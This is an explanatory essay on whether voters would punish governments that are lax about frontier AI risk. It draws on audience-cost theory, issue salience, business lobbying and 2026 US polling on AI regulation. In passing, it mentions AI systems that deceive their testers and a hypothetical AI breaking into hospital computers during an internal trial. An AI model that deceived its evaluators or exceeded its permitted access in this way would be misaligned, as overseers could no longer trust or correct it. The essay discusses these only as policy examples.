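# Public concern about frontier AI risk and whether voters would punish lax governments

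## What a domestic audience cost is and why public attention matters

A domestic audience cost is the loss of support a government suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Political scientists first used the idea to explain why one state believes another's threats in a military crisis, and scholars have since applied it to trade agreements, international law and climate pledges. It is relevant to AI because governments have started to make rules and promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They are partly motivated by worry over catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction, as distinct from harms to jobs, privacy or local resources. No world authority can make a government keep such promises, but other states can press it to, and so can its own voters if they care enough.

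### Fearon's idea

Two states in a dispute over territory each have a reason to bluff about their readiness to fight, so neither learns much from a threat that has no consequences for the state making it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) addresses this problem by modeling a crisis as a war of attrition, in which giving up does more damage the longer one has held on. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a domestic audience cost, a political penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation continues.

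When a leader makes a threat in public, voters, rivals and newspapers all hear it. If he then retreats, domestic opponents can charge him with having damaged the country's "credibility, face or honor", and his support falls. The foreign adversary can foresee that a leader who did not intend to fight would hesitate to take this risk, so it has reason to take the threat seriously. If the theory is right, the public seldom has to punish a leader for retreating.

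*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes two ways public threats can work on this account, then criticizes the account. A leader who already means to fight can show it by accepting the risk of humiliation. A leader who was undecided can commit himself by making a threat, since backing down would then do him more harm than before he spoke. If both leaders commit themselves before either has learned how determined the other is, war can follow. Fearon also concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that the balance of military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

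*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) models the logic as a game with three moves. Leader A decides whether to demand something worth 1 from Leader B. B concedes or resists. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff warA, or back down, for a payoff d, which represents the political reaction at home. In an invented example, if war is worth −0.3 to A and d is −0.5, A would rather fight than back down, so B should believe the threat and concede unless the prize is worth a war. If a milder public reaction raises d to −0.1, with the armies and the prize unchanged, A would rather back down, and B should resist.

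Scholars dispute whether d is negative at all. Tomz reports that some expect citizens to see a retreat as damaging to the country's reputation or as proof of incompetence. Others expect no reaction, either because citizens accept bluffing as a sensible tactic or because they look only at how the crisis turned out. A few expect citizens to reward the leader for trying.

Leaders can face audience costs for breaking promises as well as for failing to carry out threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, wrote of the costs that leaders suffer if they do not follow through on a "threat or commitment", and a promise to other governments is a commitment. For example, a government might pledge to other governments that it will make its AI developers submit their strongest systems to outside testing. If its voters would punish it for dropping the pledge, other governments have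 some reason to believe it and to bind their own developers. If its voters would not notice, other governments have little more than its goodwill to rely on.

Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record because leaders who expect punishment avoid the conduct that would provoke it. The cases in which the public would have reacted most harshly therefore rarely occur, a problem Tomz calls strategic selection bias. A record with no punished governments could mean that the public does not care, or that politicians fear the public too much to provoke it.

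Politicians' expectations therefore matter as much as voters' reactions. In 2006 Tomz and three students asked 47 members of the British House of Commons to judge an imaginary crisis. Fifty-nine percent of those who read about a prime minister who threatened an invader and then did nothing thought that most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out from the start. The groups were small (27 and 20 people), but the gap is good evidence that some politicians take audience costs into account. Because the subject was war, it is not evidence that they do so on AI. The members also did not see such costs as unique to democracies. When asked whether a democrat or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 percent of those interviewed chose the democrat, 32 percent chose the dictator, and the rest saw no difference.

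### Broken promises and disliked policies

A government that goes back on its word usually breaks a promise and adopts a different policy from the one it promised. Voters may object to either. The inconsistency cost is the support the government loses for breaking its word, whatever the policy. The policy cost is the support it loses because voters dislike the policy itself, whether or not it had promised anything.

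Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, illustrates this distinction with a worker who would lose her job if her country lowered a tariff. If the government broke a trade agreement by refusing to lower it, she would be unlikely to mind. Chaudoin also points to Kenya, which in 2005 ratified the treaty that gives the International Criminal Court its powers. After violence followed the 2007 presidential election, the court pursued six suspects from both political camps. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy about this, compared with 44 percent in the Central region. The treaty bound the whole country equally, so respect for Kenya's word can hardly explain the gap. Chaudoin thinks the gap very probably depended on whether people liked the accused politicians.

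A government can also incur either cost without the other on AI. Suppose a government has no law on frontier AI and has never promised anything about it. A company releases a system that can help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, and ministers decline to act. The government is lax but has broken no promise, so any support it loses is policy cost. Now suppose a government assured the industry during an election campaign that it would rely on voluntary codes. Once in office, it breaks that promise by passing a strict law with compulsory testing and heavy fines, so it is not lax. Voters who dislike such reversals may hold this against it, and any support it loses for that reason is inconsistency cost, even if those voters like the law.

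Only the inconsistency cost is an audience cost in Fearon's strict sense. Snyder and Borghard defend that narrow usage against scholars who apply the term to any public discontent with a leader who seems weak, partly because of what they found in crises since 1945. In hardly any did inconsistency itself do a leader much harm, and in none did a dovish public punish a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When leaders were punished for backing down, the public had usually wanted a hard line to begin with, which makes it difficult to separate the penalty for bluffing from the penalty for defying voters. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that some people who disapprove of an empty threat object to the threat itself and would have disapproved even if the leader had carried it out.

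A fall in approval after a broken pledge does not by itself show whether voters objected to the broken promise or to the policy. The distinction matters a good deal for international promises, though it may matter little to a minister deciding whether to neglect AI rules, who loses votes either way. If voters react only to policy, signing a pledge adds nothing to the pressure on a government, and a country whose public does not care about AI rules cannot make itself more trustworthy by promising to have them. The wider sense of "audience cost", which includes the penalty for the policy itself, suits the question of whether voters would punish laxity of any kind, while the strict sense suits the question of whether a promise binds a government.

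### What a government can be lax about

Lax frontier AI conduct is a government's failure to set, enforce or keep rules and promises meant to prevent severe harm from frontier AI. Much of it would involve domestic rules for the companies that build these systems. A government might never require developers to test a system before release, protect it from theft or report dangerous behavior. Or it might require all of this by law but employ nobody to check compliance. Voters would probably find the second failure harder to spot, because ministers can point to the law.

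International pledges are different because a government that breaks its word may face an inconsistency cost. The size of that cost depends on the pledge's wording. Snyder and Borghard observe that leaders in military crises seldom commit themselves unambiguously. They leave open when, where and how they will respond, so they can later explain that the adversary's action was not the kind they had in mind, that a minor gesture had already fulfilled the threat, or that they will act later. AI pledges can leave room for the same excuses. A government that has promised to "manage risks responsibly" can do almost anything without visibly breaking its promise, but critics could more easily hold it to a promise to block, from a named date, the release of any system that has not passed an independent test.

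Voters can also judge a government by how it responds to incidents. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers during a company's internal trial. The government can investigate, compel the company to hand over its records and change the rules, or it can accept the company's assurances and let the matter drop. Incidents are more visible to the public than missing laws. A voter who could not name any provision of AI law can still form a view about whether ministers acted after the break-in.

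### Concern, support and salience

A voter might be aware that some AI systems deceive the people who test them, fear that such systems could one day escape human control, and tell a pollster that the government should make companies prove their systems safe before releasing them. She might still prefer a candidate's plan for grocery prices and vote for him, even though he opposes any regulation of AI.

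Ruth is honest and clear about her views, but AI has little salience for her. Salience is the weight a person gives an issue when judging a government or choosing how to vote, as distinct from their opinion on the issue. Suppose she rates the two candidates out of ten on each issue. Her candidate gets 8 on prices and 2 on AI, and his opponent gets 6 on prices and 9 on AI. If AI carries a tenth of the weight in her decision and prices the rest, her candidate scores 7.4 and the opponent 6.3. She would switch only if the weight of AI rose above two ninths, or about 22 percent. If the weight stayed at a tenth, she could become far more frightened of AI and lower her candidate's AI score to 0 without changing her vote.

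The weight voters give an issue can change for reasons that have little to do with the issue. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that temporarily pushes immigration out of voters' minds, even though nothing about immigration has changed. These weights are also hard to measure, and the same article notes that some researchers doubt that what people call important in a survey predicts their votes very well. Measurement is the main difficulty for AI, because large majorities tell pollsters that they are worried and want regulation, but the share of voters for whom the issue seems to count ranges from about 1 percent to over half, depending on how the pollster asks. Whether voters can punish a government over an issue they give little weight is a theoretical question.

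### From foreign critics to home voters

Few voters will read an international declaration on AI, so someone has to tell them when their government has broken one, and that may be a foreign government. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz studied this kind of criticism for the Paris Agreement on climate change, which, like most promises about AI, has no legal or economic sanctions behind it. Drawing on human rights research, they describe how criticism from abroad could inform voters of a breach, persuade them that conduct they had accepted was wrong, or show them what their country stands to lose by looking unreliable. Those voters could then press their own government to comply, giving the foreign critic influence it could not have had directly. But voters may instead rally behind their leaders against a perceived insult to the nation,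 and politicians can encourage this. Voters may also distrust the critic's motives, or decide that complying would be worse than a bad reputation abroad. With AI, they could easily suspect that a rival power complaining about their country's lax rules wants to slow a competitor down. The criticism also has to reach people who care at least somewhat about the issue.

### The question

Whether the public of any country would punish its government for lax conduct on frontier AI depends on whether people disapprove of that conduct when they learn of it, and on whether their disapproval changes votes or government behavior. Polls and survey experiments mostly measure disapproval. Evidence of its effects comes from rankings of issues, election results and the record of governments that were in fact lax. This evidence is thinner and harder to interpret, because a government may lose an election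 for many reasons at once. A government may also tighten its rules because its ministers fear a backlash that never comes, so public opinion can change policy even if nobody votes on the basis of AI.

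## The theory that voters punish only on issues they weigh heavily

A government loses votes over lax conduct on frontier AI only if voters notice the conduct, hold the government responsible for it, disapprove of it, care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote, and believe an opponent would do better. For example, a decision that every voter would disapprove of loses the government no votes if none of them hear about it. The prospect of losing votes changes what the government does only if its leader expects all of these conditions to be met.

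### Testing the chain against frontier AI

Gartzke and Lupu say in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that the assumption of an informed public deserves more scrutiny. Most people know little about politics, especially foreign policy, and the media may not tell them what their leaders have promised or done. Potter and Baum therefore argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (2010) that audience costs require a free press, since the public has no other reliable way to learn whether a leader's policy has failed.

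Missing or unenforced AI rules attract less notice than incidents, and companies hold most of the evidence about incidents. If the law does not require a developer to report when its system deceives testers, voters may never hear of it, so the laxest governments may be the hardest for voters to identify.

Voters who learn of a harm may not connect it to the government. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can trace a harm to a legislator only if they can perceive the effect, identify a government action as its cause, and see the legislator's part in that action. If criminals used an AI system to shut down a regional power grid, voters would notice the blackout, but they could blame the criminals, the utility that neglected its security, or the company that built the system, which may be in another country. A minister who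 never proposed a law has taken no action for them to trace.

Disapproval is the easier condition for frontier AI to meet, since large majorities say they want regulation. But people who want regulation in general may not disapprove of a particular lapse. Someone who favors compulsory testing might accept a delay if ministers said that strict rules would help a rival country, or that new information had made the old promise unwise. Snyder and Borghard cite survey research by Levendusky and Horowitz in which leaders who backed away from a threat faced a much smaller penalty if they said new information had changed their decision.

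A voter who disapproves also needs someone better to vote for. *Still Not Important Enough*, a study of the pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election, treats knowledge of the candidates' policy stances as critical to holding politicians accountable. Few voters could say how two candidates differ on testing frontier AI, and the candidates may not differ at all. If the main parties are equally lax, a worried voter can only stay at home, choose a minor party or vote for one of the main parties anyway.

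A minister may overestimate the political danger of doing nothing about AI after seeing that most people want regulation, or underestimate it after seeing that few name AI as a priority. Ministers can misjudge the danger because they don't know how much the issue weighs in people's votes. Theorists have mostly concluded that any given issue weighs heavily for only a few voters.

### Issue publics

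An issue public is the minority of citizens who care intensely about one issue and follow it. The political scientist Philip Converse developed the idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers to the same policy question changed between interviews, though there was no sign of a general shift in opinion. On a typical issue, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real view and chose an answer because an interviewer had asked for one. A smaller group held stable opinions, and its members differed from issue to issue. A farmer, for example, might follow farm prices closely and ignore foreign aid.

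If Converse is right, a government that defies a majority on a little-noticed issue has less to fear than the polls suggest. Many people in that majority have barely thought about the issue and would not remember on election day what the government did. Some would adopt the view of a candidate they already liked for other reasons, so their opinions on AI would match their votes without having influenced them.

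The psychologist Jon Krosnick tested whether people give more weight to the issues they care about. *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (Krosnick 1988) acknowledged that most of the existing evidence gave surprisingly little support to this idea. Krosnick reexamined the question with methods he considered more appropriate, and his account of the wider research program, *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990), supported the idea. Americans for whom a policy issue was personally important tended to think about it often, to see the presidential candidates as far apart on it, and to choose between candidates partly on that basis. Researchers have continued to get mixed results, partly because it is hard to tell from surveys whether an issue shaped a vote or the voter picked up the issue from a candidate.

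Krosnick's findings suggest that the conditions in the chain tend to occur together in the same people. Someone who thinks about AI every week is more likely to hear that a government has dropped a testing rule and to know which opponent objected. Such a person may meet every condition, while most others may fail to meet several.

Voters who care most about AI may care about different aspects of it. One might rank AI as the top issue because a data center has raised his electricity bill, and another because she fears losing her job to software. A government that restricted data centers and retrained workers might keep both of their votes while doing nothing about catastrophic AI risk.

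### Quiet politics

When voters ignore an issue, the people who follow it have more influence, and they often work for the companies concerned. Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Workers can lose their jobs in takeovers, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, and parties and legislatures largely stay away. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes how well business lobbying works in these conditions.

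Politicians can leave such a field to managers without being corrupt or foolish. Culpepper explains that a party challenging the managers would have to develop expertise in a dull subject and then fight a well-informed opponent, with little electoral reward if it won. He expects this to change when voters start to care, and in a later chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he summarizes the book's finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

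Rules for frontier AI have much in common with takeover rules. A standard for testing whether a system can help someone build a pathogen is technical, and the developer usually understands the system better than the regulator does. If the developer suggests a weaker test and the regulator accepts it, few people outside the industry will know. This can happen even while AI is constantly in the news, because people who argue about chatbots and jobs may ignore the wording of a safety standard. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) judged that lobbying on low-salience issues was still thriving after a decade in which populism had made politics much noisier.

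An issue can also stop being quiet quickly. In an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, published as *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper compares corporate scandals to earthquakes that release pressure built up in public opinion. He says that Congress rejected some 200 proposals to improve food hygiene between 1880 and 1900, while a handful of meatpackers dominated the industry. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the packing plants, and federal regulation followed. He sees the same blockage in AI today, where large majorities favor some regulation but little is in force.

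Culpepper emphasizes people who have prepared a reform in advance and use a scandal to push for it, since a scandal is not enough by itself. In 2018 journalists revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. Members of both parties in Congress criticized Facebook's founder, but no federal law followed. In California, a property developer named Alastair McTaggart threatened to put strict privacy rules to a referendum, and the technology companies agreed to a state law instead. When amendments threatened to weaken the law in 2020, he won a second referendum to protect it. Politicians and companies reacted because a previously obscure subject had become dangerous to ignore, and voters did not have to remove a government.

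Culpepper also describes how scandals lose this effect once an issue divides the parties, as climate change now does in the United States. Supporters of each party then interpret a corporate scandal to suit their own side. The same can happen if the executive at the center is a partisan figure, as Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was because of his donations to Democrats. An AI disaster might therefore produce a less united reaction if one party had already adopted AI safety as its cause.

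### A worked example with 1,000 voters

Suppose 1,000 voters all know that their government has dropped its rules for testing frontier AI, and all hold it responsible. If 65 percent disapprove, that is 650 people. If half of them already oppose the government, it can lose the votes of only the other 325. If half of those think an opponent would handle the matter better, about 162 remain. On this theory, the government would lose the votes of only those among the 162 who weigh the issue heavily.

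The outcome depends on how many of these people give the issue enough weight to change their vote. If 1 percent do, the government loses between one and two voters, or about 0.16 percentage points of the vote. If 23 percent do, it loses about 37 voters, or 3.7 points. Many governments could ignore the smaller loss, but the larger one would decide a lot of national elections. Both shares come from polls of voters' priorities and of the 2026 US midterm electorate, which used different questions.

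With the other inputs fixed, the government's loss in points is 0.1625 times the percentage of voters who weigh the issue heavily. It loses one point when that percentage is about six. If every lost voter goes to the main rival, the gap between the two parties changes by twice the loss, or about 7.5 points when 23 percent of voters weigh the issue heavily.

The inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that they are independent, so that people who weigh AI heavily are no more likely than anyone else to disapprove, to oppose the government already or to see a better opponent. Krosnick's work gives a reason to doubt this. If everyone who weighs the issue heavily disapproves and knows of a better opponent, and half of them already oppose the government, the loss is half a point at 1 percent salience and 11.5 points at 23 percent, about three times the original figures. But concern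 could also be concentrated among the government's opponents. If nine in ten of the people who would otherwise switch were never going to vote for the government, the loss at 23 percent falls to about 0.75 points.

The assumption that everyone knows about the dropped rules and blames the government is also generous. If only half had heard about them, and only half of those held the government responsible, the loss at 23 percent would fall to about 0.9 points. Some voters might also reward the government for lighter rules. If 15 percent of the 1,000 approved, and the same proportions of them were open to changing their vote and weighed the issue, the government would win back about 0.9 of the 3.7 points.

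The government's loss cannot exceed the share of people who weigh the issue heavily enough to vote on it. If that share is 1 percent, the government can lose at most one percentage point, even if all of those people used to support it, now disapprove and like the opposition's plan.

### Leaders who fear a future backlash

The example covers only what voters would do now, but politicians also think about what voters might do later. V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians pay close attention to latent opinion, views that are inactive but that an event or an opponent could arouse. Polls taken before a crisis measure latent opinion badly because people have not yet had a reason to form it, so politicians have to guess how voters would react.

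In his theory of lawmaking, Arnold argued that before a controversial vote, legislators guess how inattentive citizens would respond if someone drew the matter to their attention. A challenger, a journalist or an interest group could do this at the next election with a single advertisement linking a harm to the vote that allowed it. Legislators can therefore refuse to support a measure that almost nobody is following.

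On this theory, a government might tighten its AI rules even while only about 1 percent of voters weigh the issue heavily. Suppose its advisers see a one in ten chance that an AI disaster will raise that share to 23 percent before the next election. With the inputs above, the government's expected loss is about 0.5 points, more than three times the loss if the share stays at 1 percent. A cautious leader might care more about the chance of losing 3.7 points than about this average.

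Culpepper and Arnold seem to disagree about low-salience issues. The politicians in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* leave these issues to managers, while Arnold's legislators worry about them. Both may be right about different issues. An advertisement about takeover rules would probably not make voters furious, but one about a politician who voted against safety tests a year before an AI-assisted epidemic might. But Arnold's legislators fear only harms that voters could trace to them, and the harms from lax AI rules might appear long after the responsible ministers have left office. Ministers may also fear blame for slow growth or for losing a technological race, and those fears favor lax rules.

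### Small groups of determined voters

An issue public of 1 percent can still matter in a close election or a primary. A loss of 0.16 points in a contest with a million votes is about 1,600 votes. If they all go to the rival, the margin changes by about 3,250, and some elections are closer than that. The effect is larger in a primary, where a party's supporters choose its candidate and few people vote. If 200 of the 1,000 voters vote in the ruling party's primary, including six of the ten who care most about AI, those six make up 3 percent of the turnout. In a district that one party always wins, the primary may be the only vote the incumbent has to worry about.

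Legislators might court such voters because doing so carries little political risk while most of the public is indifferent. But opponents of regulation can also press legislators. An AI company can finance a primary challenger who promises lighter rules, and a few thousand local workers whose jobs depend on data centers may be as determined as the people who fear a catastrophe. A small group's influence therefore depends on whether an equally committed group opposes it. This influence also operates district by district, so it affects individual legislators more than the head of a national government.

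### The dispute over military crises

A more basic objection to the theory is that if voters do not punish leaders even over war, they seem unlikely to do so over AI. Snyder and Borghard came close to this conclusion about war after looking at the crises since 1945 that seemed most favorable to Fearon's theory. They found that leaders keep their threats vague and that voters care more about policy than about consistency. They also argue that the public worries about national honor whether or not a leader has made a threat, and they see little evidence that authoritarian governments that receive threats think about audience costs.

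The theory's clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt took control of the canal, Britain and France issued an ultimatum, attacked, and then withdrew under American pressure. Neither prime minister suffered much at home for this humiliating retreat from a public threat. In September, 34 percent of Britons had approved of the idea of an ultimatum and 49 percent had disapproved. After the cease-fire, 53 percent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. His critics mostly attacked him for using force and for misleading Parliament. Eden resigned for health reasons in January 1957, and his party increased its majority in 1959. Voters did not punish him for abandoning a policy that many of them had opposed.

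President Jimmy Carter's approval rating rose from 32 to 61 percent in the weeks after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in November 1979. By January, 58 percent of Americans wanted stronger action, but Carter did not threaten force to free the hostages until April. He lost the 1980 election. Because the public had become impatient before he made a threat, Snyder and Borghard attribute the political damage to a policy that seemed weak and incompetent.

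The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar view in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers a dozen great-power crises between 1875 and 1962. He argued that democratic leaders usually avoid statements that would limit their options, that adversaries take little notice when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. In a later forum, *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), he concluded that President Kennedy did not feel bound to do whatever it took to prevent South Vietnam's defeat, despite his strong public rhetoric. Two of the commentators, Robert Jervis and Fredrik Logevall, largely agreed about audience costs but thought that domestic politics more broadly had mattered a good deal to Kennedy.

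Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replies that the critics rely on the idea they reject. He asks why leaders would take such trouble to avoid clear commitments if they could break them without penalty. He cites one of Trachtenberg's own cases in support. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government then suffered serious political damage at home for a settlement that the public saw as a defeat. Slantchev has a point, though he acknowledges that leaders might also avoid clear threats for fear of provoking the enemy.

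Gartzke and Lupu share the critics' doubts about audience costs but question whether historical cases can settle the matter. A leader who planned to use public anger to tie his own hands would probably not write this down, because the public might not cooperate if it learned of the plan. They accept that the theory deserves some suspicion simply because it is so hard to test.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* answers the critics more directly by statistically estimating each country's audience costs from its record in disputes, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. It finds that a free press is one of the important determinants, which fits the argument that voters must first learn what a leader has done. The results also suggest that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful by discouraging potential opponents from starting disputes. However, the estimates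 depend on the accuracy of the paper's bargaining model and are not based on direct observation of voters.

The evidence from military crises gives reason to doubt that voters would punish a government just for breaking an international AI pledge. It gives much less reason to doubt that they would punish a policy they disliked on an issue they cared about, and the Iran crisis suggests that they do. Politicians fear this. During the Cuban missile crisis, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon warned a colleague that accepting Soviet missiles in Cuba could give Republicans the House, and Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached. But most Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba, and ministers cannot count on as much public interest in AI rules.

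### Whether high salience is necessary

One kind of punishment, a loss of several points in a national election because of AI, requires the general public to weigh the issue heavily. If only 1 percent of voters do, such a loss is impossible, however many people disapprove.

Voters can influence a government's conduct on frontier AI even when the issue is not highly salient to most of them. A small issue public can threaten a legislator in a primary or a close race, and a government can change its rules because it fears what voters would do after a disaster. These routes still depend on salience to some degree. The issue public has to exist in the right districts, and the fear is plausible only if politicians believe voters could come to care and would know whom to blame. High mass salience is the most reliable route, because the others depend on local circumstances or on what politicians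 imagine voters might do.

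## What Americans say about AI catastrophe and regulation

In 2026 polls with large samples and several different questions, most Americans said their government had done too little about AI. Pollsters also found that many more people worry about hacking, privacy and jobs than about extinction. Many want the country to keep up with China, and about half see neither party as better able to handle AI.

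### Support for regulation

Between February 17 and March 20, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 percent said too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) said too little. The center repeated the question between June 16 and July 19 with 1,320 people, most of whom had taken part in the first survey, and 68 percent said too little, a rise within the margin of error.

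In a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from October 9 to 13, two-thirds said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, as did 54 percent of Republicans (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH). YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online between March 31 and April 2 and found that 48 percent wanted AI to be "much more regulated," 27 percent wanted it "somewhat more regulated," and 4 percent wanted less regulation.

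Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of a similar question that AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 64 percent said too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

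Americans are less sure about particular AI policies than about regulation in general. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1 percent had no answer on whether the government had done enough, but 33 percent of the same people were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In YouGov's survey, 11 percent were unsure whether they wanted more regulation. When asked whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 40 percent were opposed, 31 percent were in favor and 30 percent were unsure. Blocking state laws without passing a federal one would clearly be lax, but because only 40 percent opposed blocking state laws, a government that did this would probably meet less disapproval than the general questions about regulation suggest.

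### Which harms worry people most

The October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos is the most useful for comparing worries because the pollsters asked about several risks in the same way. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction, with Democrats (40 percent) more likely to do so than Republicans (24 percent). Majorities of both parties were alarmed about hacking and jobs.

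Other pollsters, who did not ask about hacking, found that privacy came first or tied for first. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, splitting the areas between two surveys. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61 percent on children's safety online, and 58 percent on jobs. In an April poll of voters, Fox News found that 63 percent thought AI hurt privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation. Pew found that 71 percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and in a June survey of 3,488 adults, the same share expected it to lead to fewer jobs. The most common worry therefore seems to be the security of computers and personal data, with jobs close behind.

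Hacking overlaps with catastrophic AI risk, because rules for frontier AI often cover a system's ability to break into computers. But someone who sees a high risk of hacking could be thinking of a stolen bank password or an attack on the power grid. A government could reduce worry about stolen passwords with better consumer protection and still have no rules for the most capable systems.

Polls about control are also hard to interpret. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" might mean preventing an AI system from escaping its developers or having a person review a decision to refuse a loan, so the share who fear an AI takeover could be much smaller than eight in ten. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the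 Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator* (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Both majorities are larger than the 33 percent who see a high risk of extinction, which is unsurprising, since an AI system could harm people without killing everyone.

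Data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, are a separate source of anger. In the October poll, 66 percent of adults opposed building new ones in the United States and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. Between Annenberg's two surveys, taken four months apart, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent. It rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part in both. Over the same period, opinion barely changed on whether the government had done enough to regulate AI or whether AI would be bad for the country.

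### Competition with China and medical benefits

Many of the same people see reasons to continue developing AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, based on the June survey, found that 43 percent thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not important at all. The share who considered it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent), and higher among people aged 65 and over (56 percent) than adults under 30 (26 percent). A politician who defends light regulation as a way to beat China therefore appeals mainly to older and Republican voters.

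Americans are most optimistic about AI in medicine. In Annenberg's first survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and 16 percent expected a negative one. It was the only one of the 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. CBS News also found some optimism about medical treatments. In the October ABC poll, half of adults said AI was good for them personally, although 57 percent thought it was bad for society.

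In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The wording slightly favors caution because it mentions a benefit of caution but no cost. When the polling company Change Research included a cost in April 2026, most voters still preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. This is better evidence that voters prefer caution, though that preference might weaken in an election, when they would hear the argument about China many times and from politicians they trust.

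Most people want AI development to slow down but not stop. In the CBS poll, most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. They seem to want the country to be ahead of China while moving more slowly than it is now, and it is not clear which they would give up if they had to choose.

Support for a halt depends on how the pollster describes it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. These shares total well over 100 percent, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. A pause until safety is proven sounds temporary, and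 people can support one while rejecting a permanent stop. Both results are evidence that the public wants caution, but they don't show which policy would satisfy it.

### How the question affects the answer

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a January 2025 review of the polling literature from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. Polls about extinction, for example, have differed in all three. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI, asked 1,001 voters about the worst outcomes in a poll it shared with Axios (*Exclusive poll*, 2023). The same year YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. In 2026 the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008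 registered voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | Axios, July 2023 | 86% |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Axios, July 2023 | about 75% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, 2023 | 46% |
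| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |

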